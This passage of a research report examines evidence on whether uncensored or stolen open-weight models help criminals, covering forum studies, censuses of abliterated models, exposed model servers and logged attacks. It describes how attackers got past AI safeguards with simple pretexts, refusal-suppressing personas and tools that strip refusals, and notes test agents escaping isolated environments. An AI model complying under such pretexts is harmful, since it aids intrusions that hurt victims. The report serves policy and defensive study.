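Hughes and colleagues give two explanations for the lack of disruption, which have opposite implications for stolen weights. If criminals gain little from AI because scripts and services already meet their needs, a stolen frontier model would not change much. But if safeguards have kept the best models from helping them, theft would remove that obstacle. A jailbreak for a stolen model would keep working indefinitely, and the thief would not have to accept a weaker model in exchange.

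Criminals' poor results with the open-weight models of 2023 to 2025 are consistent with both explanations. Anyone can run these models without safeguards, which should help to separate the two, but they were also weaker than the closed models.

### A smaller study that included vetted forums

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read far fewer threads than the Cambridge group but covered some forums that admit only invited or vetted members. They used a search tool from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. The tool returned 12,707 threads for January to July 2025, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about sexual images or automated cryptocurrency trading, as well as long lists of free tools.

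Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level as high in 31.9 per cent of the threads, medium in 28.2 per cent and low in 39.9 per cent. Despite the technical skill shown in some threads, they concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. Forum members were more hopeful about using AI for scams than for malware, and the most common theme was how to misuse mainstream products. Members named 27 dark AI products, but they mentioned most of these only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams.

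Sixty-one threads discussed legally available models. ChatGPT came up in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, Llama in six and Mistral in five. Grok was also counted among the open-source tools, although the Grok 3 that one member praised was a closed model. Mentions of DeepSeek may not reflect interest in open weights either, because the company also offers its model through its own website.

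Forum members liked open models because they refuse fewer requests and keep conversations private. Cost seems to have mattered less. Many believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. But members also doubted that a model they ran at home would be good enough. In June 2025 a member of XSS, a Russian-language forum, wrote that people who run their own models would never get even 1 per cent of what commercial models offer.

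People who lacked the skill to run a model privately were not necessarily unable to do so. On Dread, one person offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model for illegal questions, and two others volunteered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports similar help in a search of three forums for the names of uncensored models, though only 32 of 16,106 listings turned out to involve such models. Twenty of the 32 promoted products like WormGPT, and the other 12 included posts in which skilled members explained how to run a model locally. Someone who obtained stolen weights could look for the same kind of help, though a frontier model would need much more hardware than most of these people have.

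Hughes and colleagues say that their results match those of Dupont and colleagues. The agreement is useful because the two groups selected threads differently and Dupont and colleagues found the same doubts on forums with stricter entry requirements. Both studies still depend on what people chose to post.

### Talk about newer open models

Most of this material predates the strongest open models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, performed about as well as leading American models in two security companies' tests of cybersecurity work. Within days of its release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security, cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

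Simple pretexts were enough, such as claiming to protect one's own company. These members were discussing wording rather than changes to the weights, so some may have been using a hosted copy that a provider could monitor. Baker also said that much AI-written malware was still poor and that criminals did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions. Roye Bass of another security company, Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now build their own tools instead of buying dark AI. Bass was judging what the model makes possible and did not describe anyone doing it.

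Participants in a thread that the security company Cyberoo analysed in 2026 showed more practical experience. They discussed versions of GLM-5 and Qwen that did not refuse requests, which they ran on their own servers or on rented machines. They complained about the cost of hardware and about code that called non-existent functions or did not compile. Even those who recommended such models treated the output as a draft. They used these models alongside Claude and Gemini, giving each model the part of the job it did best or was least likely to refuse.

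Observers disagree about which models criminals prefer. Hughes and colleagues saw large-scale adoption of Claude in 2026. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes criminals shifting to uncensored open-weight models because they are predictable, private and good enough for many tasks. ReliaQuest, which sells security services, supports this with selected posts and gives no counts. Both could be right if criminals use closed models for ordinary programming and open ones for tasks the closed models refuse.

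ReliaQuest also found people trying to buy access to strong models with fewer restrictions. Some AI companies give vetted security teams accounts that allow more hacking-related work. One forum member called such accounts the only stable option, saying that even the smartest model was useless if its restrictions held. Another claimed to have paid $500 for one, and a seller raised the price from $140 to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real. Still, the posts are closer to evidence of demand for stolen frontier weights than most forum talk about open models, because these buyers wanted models that were both highly capable and free of safeguards.

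Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports mixed reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Some established forum members doubted that the best models were as good as their developers claimed, while others speculated about what they could do with such models. In the same month, someone shared a free security-testing program that runs on a local model and encouraged others to find malicious uses for such tools, though Sophos does not report that anyone did.

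### How much silence can prove

Forum posts can overstate or understate how much criminals use language models. People exaggerate to impress others or to sell something, and those with a profitable method may keep it to themselves. Dupont and colleagues add that some posts come from undercover security analysts, who have to take part in discussions to keep their access. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums reveal little about closed groups and larger criminal organisations, and that some people only talk in private.

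Hughes and colleagues argue that success would still leave signs. When earlier methods worked, forum members soon began selling tools, guides and services based on them. Anyone who could show that AI turned beginners into capable hackers would gain customers and status. The researchers looked for such a market in AI tools for running attacks or managing networks of infected computers, and found none.

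This argument is reasonable for methods that people can profitably sell. It is weaker for a small group that uses a model in its own attacks and has nothing to advertise. It is also impossible to tell from the amount of discussion alone whether a decline followed success. Talk about using AI to write articles for websites peaked early and then fell, and Hughes and colleagues think it fell because the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. Talk about dark AI also fell, but they report that discussion of jailbreaks for mainstream models largely replaced it, and that many members had described the dark AI products as not very useful.

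Some of the signs that Hughes and colleagues were looking for appeared in 2026. They report that forum members now advertise and seek AI skills, and Sophos has seen more offers to hire AI specialists since January. Sellers also advertise malware tools that they say use AI, but Sophos has not checked whether the tools work. So far, there is clearer evidence of a market for accounts and technical help than of anyone selling a working attack tool built on an open model.

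Hughes and colleagues regard stories of AI escaping human control as science fiction, and their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic". They have no security products to sell, but they may be quicker than a security company to see a failed experiment as typical. Their data also end on 10 July 2026, before GLM-5.3 appeared. That model was so capable at hacking that Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

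## Counts of uncensored models and the software built on them

Researchers can count publicly shared uncensored models but can't observe most of their users. Most of these models are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and much of the software built on them is on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Two research teams have surveyed both sites. Their results confirm that small actors have had easy access to uncensored models, as the proxy argument assumes, but provide much less evidence about what anyone did with them.

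### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

Three of the four researchers behind Malla also worked on *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which appeared in August 2025. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models, too many to install and test, and many of their pages do not mention whether the model has safeguards. So the researchers searched the site for 15 terms, such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", usually sexual), and for the names of 41 well-known open models. They added models from a directory and from chat services that advertised uncensored answers, for a total of 17,104 candidates.

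The researchers then mapped the links between these models and datasets as a network. People usually make a new model by training an existing one further, merging it with another or compressing it, and the new model's page often names its parent and its training data. For example, one page did not mention safeguards but listed a dataset known to contain harmful material, so the model was probably uncensored. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, and trained a program to classify the others from their descriptions and links.

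The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. In tests on labelled models not used in its training, its precision and recall were both about 99 per cent, compared with 83 and 74 per cent for a simple keyword search. The program probably does worse on unlabelled models, because most of the uncensored models in these tests were openly described as uncensored. As a further check, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 106 models. Uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the requests without a recognisable refusal, while safeguarded models did so for 23 per cent.

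The study counts a model as uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or it never had any. Its count therefore includes GPT-J, the model behind the first WormGPT, and Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with almost 20 million downloads. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Seven ordinary releases from EleutherAI and Mistral AI account for about 73 million of those, or 40 per cent, so the download figures are a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

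Model pages also give some idea of what the makers intended. The researchers found 3,446 models described as suitable for explicit role-play and 2,411 for sexual content, but only 413, or less than 4 per cent, for offensive cybersecurity.

### Why the totals differ

The second census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted only models from which someone had intentionally removed safeguards. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

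10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, less than a third of the first census's total. Most of the difference comes from compressed copies, which the first census counted and 10a Labs listed separately. These copies store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a home computer.

| | August 2025 census | September 2026 census |
|---|---|---|
| Upload dates covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
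| Models counted | Any without proper safeguards | Only those with safeguards deliberately removed |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 merged models) |
| All models | 11,598 | 12,182 |

The totals in the last row are close partly by coincidence. The first census had a broader definition and included models from 2022 and 2023, while the second covered a later period in which people were producing uncensored models much faster. Search terms also affect the totals, because words like "NSFW" bring in many role-play models that a search for altered safeguards might miss.

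A third count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), used a list of keywords, including "roleplay" and "jailbreak", and found 8,608 repositories, the Hugging Face pages that hold a model's files. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models. All three studies found thousands of uncensored models, but the exact count depends on the definition used.

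### How copying defeats removal

The people who make uncensored models and the people who redistribute them are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61 per cent had published only one model, and at least 1,011 accounts that redistributed models as compressed copies. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. The busiest account takes requests from the public and has made 2,905 copies of uncensored models using a partly automated process.

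Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. The other originals average slightly under two copies each, and some may have none. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies in other people's accounts and on other websites remain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 3,826 of the uncensored models it studied, or 33 per cent, were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites.

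10a Labs cites an account that had published 936 copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face. It reports that these models survive as copies elsewhere, but not how many. The evidence is better for image generators. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the hosting site Civitai banned models used to make sexual images of real people without their consent, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

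The same thing could happen to a stolen frontier model if the thief published it, although websites would have a stronger legal reason to delete it, since it was stolen. A thief who wanted an advantage over others would have good reason not to publish it.

### What Heretic changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model worked internally. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated a removal technique called abliteration, which can now take as little as a few minutes. Hugging Face had more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the same report.

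10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

Heretic was probably not the only cause of the increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of originals in early 2026, so if total output was near the new average, people were still making about 155 models a month by other or unidentified methods. That is well above the earlier average of 89, though that average may obscure growth that began before Heretic.

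Most of this work involves fairly small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41 per cent of all entries, because they run easily on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is more than 100 times as large. Sokhansanj found that some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied with unsafe requests as often as models with 70 billion. But small models are generally less capable, so a frontier model could be dangerous even if thousands of small ones had caused little harm.

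Running frontier weights would also take far more hardware than most users of these small models have. But producers do alter large models. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face that their producers described as abliterated or unrestricted (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). The 10a Labs count ended in March, before GLM-5.3 came out.

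### Software built on uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 per cent. People created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

This growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic increased the supply of models. 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models on a personal computer. Of the applications' instruction pages, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama and only 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it was available through Ollama. Its popularity suggests that developers choose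 a model that is easy to install rather than search through thousands of alternatives. The timing does not prove that Ollama caused the growth, since models were also improving and AI was making software quicker to write.

Removing a model from the most convenient sites might therefore reduce its use even if copies remain elsewhere. Most small actors would also find a stolen frontier model harder to use until someone packaged it for them.

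10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. These were for hacking, fraud, making malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless software, even though many of the ambiguous programs process documents. Nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

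The earlier census, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, produced a much lower figure. Two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories over seven days and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They classed only 14, or 6 per cent, as malicious, all for explicit role-play or storytelling, and judged most of the others benign. Malicious software may have become more common since, but 10a Labs also used a different definition and relied on automated classification, which Hughes and colleagues found unreliable for fine distinctions.

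The same team identified 52 websites outside GitHub that ran on uncensored models, and classed 43 as malicious. Ten of the 43 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and most of the rest offered explicit role-play or stories. The paper's summary refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but the 43 websites and the 14 GitHub applications in its results total 57.

Some of the role-play services were linked to serious abuse. One, with more than 14,000 active users, had hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these prompts and began removing them, but some users found ways around the rules. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for memberships, which cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The more expensive plans included OpenAI's closed models, so paying more did not always mean getting a less restricted model.

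There is little sign that most of the software on GitHub has many users. The 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs census had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. A star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a "like". One developer had a hacking chatbot with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25. Both ran on an existing uncensored model, and 10a Labs describes such tools as conventional applications whose malicious features come from their instructions and design. They resemble the dark AI services that added a hidden instruction to somebody else's model.

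Stars do not measure use either, and a hacking tool with no stars might still have one dangerous user. A malicious description also does not prove that the program works. To show that the software caused harm, researchers would have to find it used in an attack.

### What downloads can reveal

Hugging Face counts how often people download files from each repository, but does not publish how many different people download them. Sokhansanj explains that someone who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it again each time. The count can also be too low, because it excludes copies from other websites and some repositories do not show their figures.

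The top 5 per cent of providers account for more than 60 per cent of downloads. Most uncensored models therefore attract little interest, and the number of models is a poor guide to the number of users.

The companies that rent out models can see almost none of this use. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosted models.

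Reporters and security companies have found a few examples of criminal interest. Michigan Public cites research by the security company Alice describing a forum where someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended Heretic. This shows that people on at least one criminal forum know about Heretic, but not that anyone has used it to commit fraud.

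### Why people want models that don't refuse

In an NPR report published by Michigan Public, Weidmann said that criminals will use AI models as they use other tools. Weidmann's main objection to safeguards is that they let a few large companies decide what everyone else may ask, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also thinks restricting uncensored models would leave them in the hands of the powerful and lock in their advantage.

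There are also practical reasons to use models without safeguards. Commercial chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, said that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police could use them to simulate attacks.

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to help analyse the records of an attack in which someone using an AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is a good argument for publishing weights but a weaker one for removing refusals, because the article does not describe the model as uncensored.

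Privacy is a similar case. People who run a model on their own computer do not have to send their questions to a company, which matters to a doctor or lawyer as well as to a criminal. But an open model with its safeguards intact offers the same privacy.

"Uncensored" can also refer to political censorship. In *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, Nafnlaus (2025), a Hugging Face user, complained about a report against a dataset designed to remove Chinese censorship from models. A keyword search could easily count the resulting models alongside ones made for hacking.

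Legitimate companies also support this work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a grant to a developer of uncensored versions of Llama, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI*. 10a Labs found that a company selling access to AI models had commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Other people made 73 copies of that version, and 77 GitHub projects used it or the company's service. At least one of those projects imitated WormGPT.

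### Hugging Face's rules and their uneven enforcement

Hugging Face does not ban uncensored models as such. Its content policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Before uploading anything, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that it will produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

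The word "designed" leaves much room for interpretation. A model that answers every request will answer requests for malware, but its maker may have built it for another purpose. Hugging Face has long preferred to judge such cases individually, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the competing concerns in each context.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face's moderators step in only after a user reports a model. Of the 11,598 uncensored models it counted, 1,916 (16.5 per cent) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audience". The researchers treat this label as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged the model for breaking its rules, but the labelled models were still on the site when the researchers counted them.

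In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same maker was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. Other people's models also remained. According to its page, one of these was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. By then the chipmaker Nvidia was taking over Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker thinks makes the company's moderation a bigger issue.

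Enforcement against image tools was just as patchy. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face had removed some tools for making fake pornography of celebrities after earlier investigations, but still hosted many others.

GitHub is more permissive about hacking software. Its *Active malware or exploits* policy allows tools with both harmful and legitimate uses. GitHub assumes good intentions and may restrict such a tool only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Many of the applications that 10a Labs classed as malicious may therefore be within GitHub's rules.

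Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone was different. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn". Weidmann is already preparing for stricter enforcement and working to keep Heretic available if sites like Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

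## Traces of open models in real attacks and on exposed servers

To prove that an uncensored model helped with a crime, investigators need more than evidence that such models are available and in demand. They have to find a model in use on a server, in malware or in the logs an attacker left behind. They have found a few such traces, but the best-documented attacks relied on closed models.

### The scan for exposed servers

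Ollama, a program many people use to run models at home, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from anyone on the internet, and by default it does not require a password. In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, published a count of machines exposed this way. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

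The scans detected 36 per cent of these machines only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for most of the 7.23 million sightings. A little over 30 per cent of the machines were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, usually in compressed form, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Nearly half the machines advertised models that could call tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software.

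Machines that respond to the scanner list their models and sometimes their system prompts. SentinelOne found at least 201 machines with a standard "uncensored" prompt instructing the model to drop its safeguards, or about one in 870 of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the scanners could see only some of the prompts. The figure also excludes machines running an abliterated model with an ordinary prompt, because abliteration changes the model's weights.

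A news-agency report carried by LexisNexis lists the harmful uses that the researchers inferred, including hacking, fraud, theft of personal data, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. These are only possible uses, because a scan can show how someone has set up a machine but not what people ask it to do. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs this research at SentinelOne, nevertheless described some of the use as "obviously criminal". A machine-written entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), goes further and states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for crime. The scan did not establish this, because it found only that hackers could exploit thousands of machines and that a couple of hundred had a suspicious prompt.

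### Criminals who borrow other people's models

The owner of an exposed server could be a student, a company or a hobbyist who changed a setting without thinking about the consequences. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, let alone name their owners. Even when an attack runs through one of these servers, the owner may be a victim, because an outsider can send requests to the model while the owner pays for the electricity.

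Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented such a case in June 2026. An attacker found an Ollama server without a password, checked that it would respond, and used it to power an automated intrusion tool that Sysdig calls VAPT. Sysdig recorded how the tool used the model through the stages of an attack. A tool like this makes hundreds of requests each time it runs, which a commercial provider would limit and charge for. The exposed server did neither, and there was no customer account to trace.

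Zenity Labs (2026), another security company's research team, put decoy servers online and caught three operators using them between March and May 2026. Two of the operators connected programs for penetration testing, which simulates attacks to find weaknesses. One program, HexStrike AI, lets a model operate more than 150 hacking tools. The third operator connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions to play a character that would not refuse, and used it to work out how websites functioned. Zenity Labs found that one operator had a real target and kept ordering the model to try again, but Zenity blocked the attack before it finished.

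Criminals have also sold this kind of access. Pillar Security traced a campaign it calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar to silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to other people's model servers. A customer of such a marketplace could use an open model without knowing how to install one.

These cases show that attackers use open models, but not that they choose them for their lack of safeguards. Free computing and anonymity would be reason enough. The Codex operator tried to suppress refusals, and so evidently expected them. Penetration-testing programs also have legitimate users, and some of the people who used the decoys may have been saving money on otherwise lawful work. Running a stolen frontier model on other people's exposed servers would not be as easy, because most of the machines in the SentinelOne scan ran far smaller models.

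### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check.

PromptLock contained written prompts for a language model in place of the built-in instructions that ordinary ransomware uses to find and lock files. It sent the prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month, and ran the short scripts the model returned. According to The Hacker News (2025), the scripts searched the victim's files, copied selected data and encrypted it, and they worked on Windows, Linux and macOS. The model could also write a ransom note to suit the files affected and the kind of machine. Because the model generated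 new scripts each time, they could differ from one infection to the next, which would make them harder for antivirus programs to recognise.

The model takes up several gigabytes, too much to copy onto a victim's computer unnoticed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker would instead connect the victim's network to a remote server already running the model. An attacker using PromptLock would therefore need a server, but not an account with an AI company.

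ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The malware did not yet seem to have a function for destroying files. Some coverage was less cautious. CyberInsider's headline announced a discovery "in the wild", which in the security industry usually means that someone has used the malware against real victims. The article itself reported ESET's doubts.

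Two days after its announcement, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues had built it as Ransomware 3.0 to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack by itself. ESET then said the prototype closely resembled its samples, supporting its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept. But it maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware, as Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports.

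ESET's claim about PromptLock is defensible if ransomware means any program that could hold files to ransom. But PromptLock is no evidence about criminals, because university researchers made it and it had no victims. It does show that a fairly small open model could power ransomware when capable people designed the program around it.

The episode is a good reason to wait before accepting any claimed "first" of this kind. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including the person who wrote it, so finding malware there does not show who made it or whether anyone used it. Recovering the malware from a victim's computer is much stronger evidence of a real attack. In this case the correction took only two days because the makers came forward. A criminal developer would have had no reason to do so, and a hoaxer might have let the mistake stand to keep the attention.

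### Real attacks by unidentified models

In other cases, investigators have a real victim but can't tell which model was used. In early 2026 IBM investigated an attack by Hive0163, a group that extorts money with the Interlock ransomware. The group had kept access to a server for more than a week using a program IBM named Slopoly. IBM thinks AI probably wrote Slopoly. Its variable names indicate that its malicious purpose was evident when the script was generated, so any safeguards the model had must have failed.

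An uncensored open model would produce code like that, but so would a jailbroken closed model. Finished code rarely contains anything that identifies the model that wrote it.

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig documented an extortion attack with even more evidence of AI at work. The attacker, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, then collected passwords, moved to other machines and attacked a database. Sysdig concluded that an AI agent was operating by itself, because the commands contained running commentary and the attacker diagnosed and fixed its own errors within 31 seconds. JADEPUFFER later used ransomware to destroy a victim's trained AI model. Commentary and quick fixes like these can distinguish an agent from a human, but they don't reveal whether the agent's model was open or closed.

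### An attacker who relied on Claude and Codex

The evidence is far more complete for one hacker who used closed models. Researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) recovered more than 1,000 sessions from a compromised server where the attacker had been running Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These coding agents let a model write and run code. The server also held tools, logs and other files from attacks on at least 14 companies.

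According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker did not need to know much. Many of the instructions were vague, and Claude worked out the details. It researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and checked whether the access worked.

Claude and Codex rarely refused the hackers' requests. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts nine policy refusals from Claude and one from Codex, so fewer than one in every 100 sessions produced a refusal. The safeguards also blocked legitimate security work, as Claude refused the researchers several times while they were using it to build a tool for reading the logs.

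Criminals with more experience also use agents. Sophos (2026) describes a ransomware operator, STAC6994, who used agents to develop ways around the software that companies install to detect intruders. Sophos estimates that the same work would have taken a human developer weeks.

The attacker in the OALABS case got most of what a thief would want from stolen weights without stealing anything. The main thing the attacker lacked was protection from being noticed and cut off. This is a reason not to treat safeguards as the main difference between closed and open models in the proxy argument.

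### The hacker who switched to an uncensored model

Cisco Talos has collected a larger set of logs that attackers accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in these logs, at every skill level, worked mostly with closed models. Some had apparently taken over companies' AI accounts instead of paying for their own.

According to Cisco Talos, these hackers could often just say that they owned the system they were attacking or were taking part in a hacking competition, and did not need elaborate jailbreaks. One person who knew little about programming used a model to build software for using nearly 2,000 Android televisions to knock websites offline. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tools. A French-speaking hacker used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords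 and source code. The target list contained 9,180 machines, and the hacker appears to have collected data from 54 of them.

This looks inconsistent with forum members telling each other that jailbreaks had become hard to find. The difference may be in what people asked for. A request to test one's own server resembles a security professional's everyday work, and a developer cannot block it without losing honest customers, but a request for ransomware has fewer innocent explanations.

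One of the Talos cases does involve an uncensored model. A Spanish-speaking hacker gave an agent the persona of a criminal hacker called Alex and wanted it to find flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small applications that run inside the messaging service, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused. The hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

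After some guidance, the agent went through a list of targets without supervision and wrote reports on what it found. In at least one case it copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal, though Talos does not report that any money left the app. The hacker had also made copies of victims' apps, including one that sent users' wallet connections to a server the hacker controlled.

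This is the closest the public record comes to showing directly what missing safeguards add. The same person attempted the same task first with safeguards and then without them, and succeeded only without them. But this is a single case, and the two models may have differed in ability as well as in safeguards. Talos does not name the uncensored model or say where it ran. It was probably an altered open-weight model, since "uncensored" usually means that, but the hacker may have rented it from a company that could have cut off access.

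The table sets this case beside the others in which an open model played a part or probably did.

| Actor | Model | Task | Known harm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking hacker (Cisco Talos) | Unnamed "uncensored" model | Finding and exploiting flaws in Telegram apps | Over 1,300 users' records copied from one app | Strong for the attack; the model was probably open-weight |
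| User of the VAPT tool (Sysdig) | Model on an exposed Ollama server | Automated intrusion | Use of the server without permission | Strong for the server's role; the owner was not the attacker |
| Three operators (Zenity Labs) | Decoy model servers | Penetration-testing tools; analysis of websites | Zenity blocked an attack on a real target | Strong for the attempts; criminal purpose less certain |
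| Sellers at silver.inc (Pillar Security) | Various exposed servers | Reselling access | Unpaid use of other people's computers | Strong for the resale; weak for what buyers did |
| University researchers (ESET, NYU Tandon) | gpt-oss-20b | Prototype ransomware | None | Confirmed, but not a crime |

There may well be other cases, but in these the known harm is modest, and none of the attackers is known to have modified a model's weights. They used models that others had altered or servers that others had set up. That fits the Hugging Face censuses, in which a fairly small number of producers supply everyone else.

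### Fifty-five documented cases

*AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, by ITMO University and Positive Technologies, the Russian company that analysed the leaked chatbot code, reviews 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. These cases are the best available basis for estimating what share of AI-assisted attacks involves open models. Attackers used models to research targets, write malware, process stolen data and extort money.

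In five of the 55 cases, or 9 per cent, a model acted with complete or almost complete autonomy. Those five include lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into real systems, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Each of these groups accounts for at least one case, so at most three of the five were operations by attackers.

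CNews' *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами* (2026) reported in November that Positive Technologies' own responders had also investigated an attack carried out entirely by AI agents, their first. Because the company responds to break-ins for a living, such a late first case suggests that these attacks were still rare among its clients.

Neither the company's summary on SecurityLab nor Коммерсантъ gives the number of the 55 cases that involved open models. The incidents in the table don't supply this number either, because it is unclear which of them, if any, are among the 55.

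If a complete breakdown showed that five of the 55 cases involved open models, it would not follow that criminals use open models in 9 per cent of attacks. The 55 are only the cases that someone noticed, investigated and chose to publish, so they are a poor sample of all attacks.

### Why closed models are easier to catch

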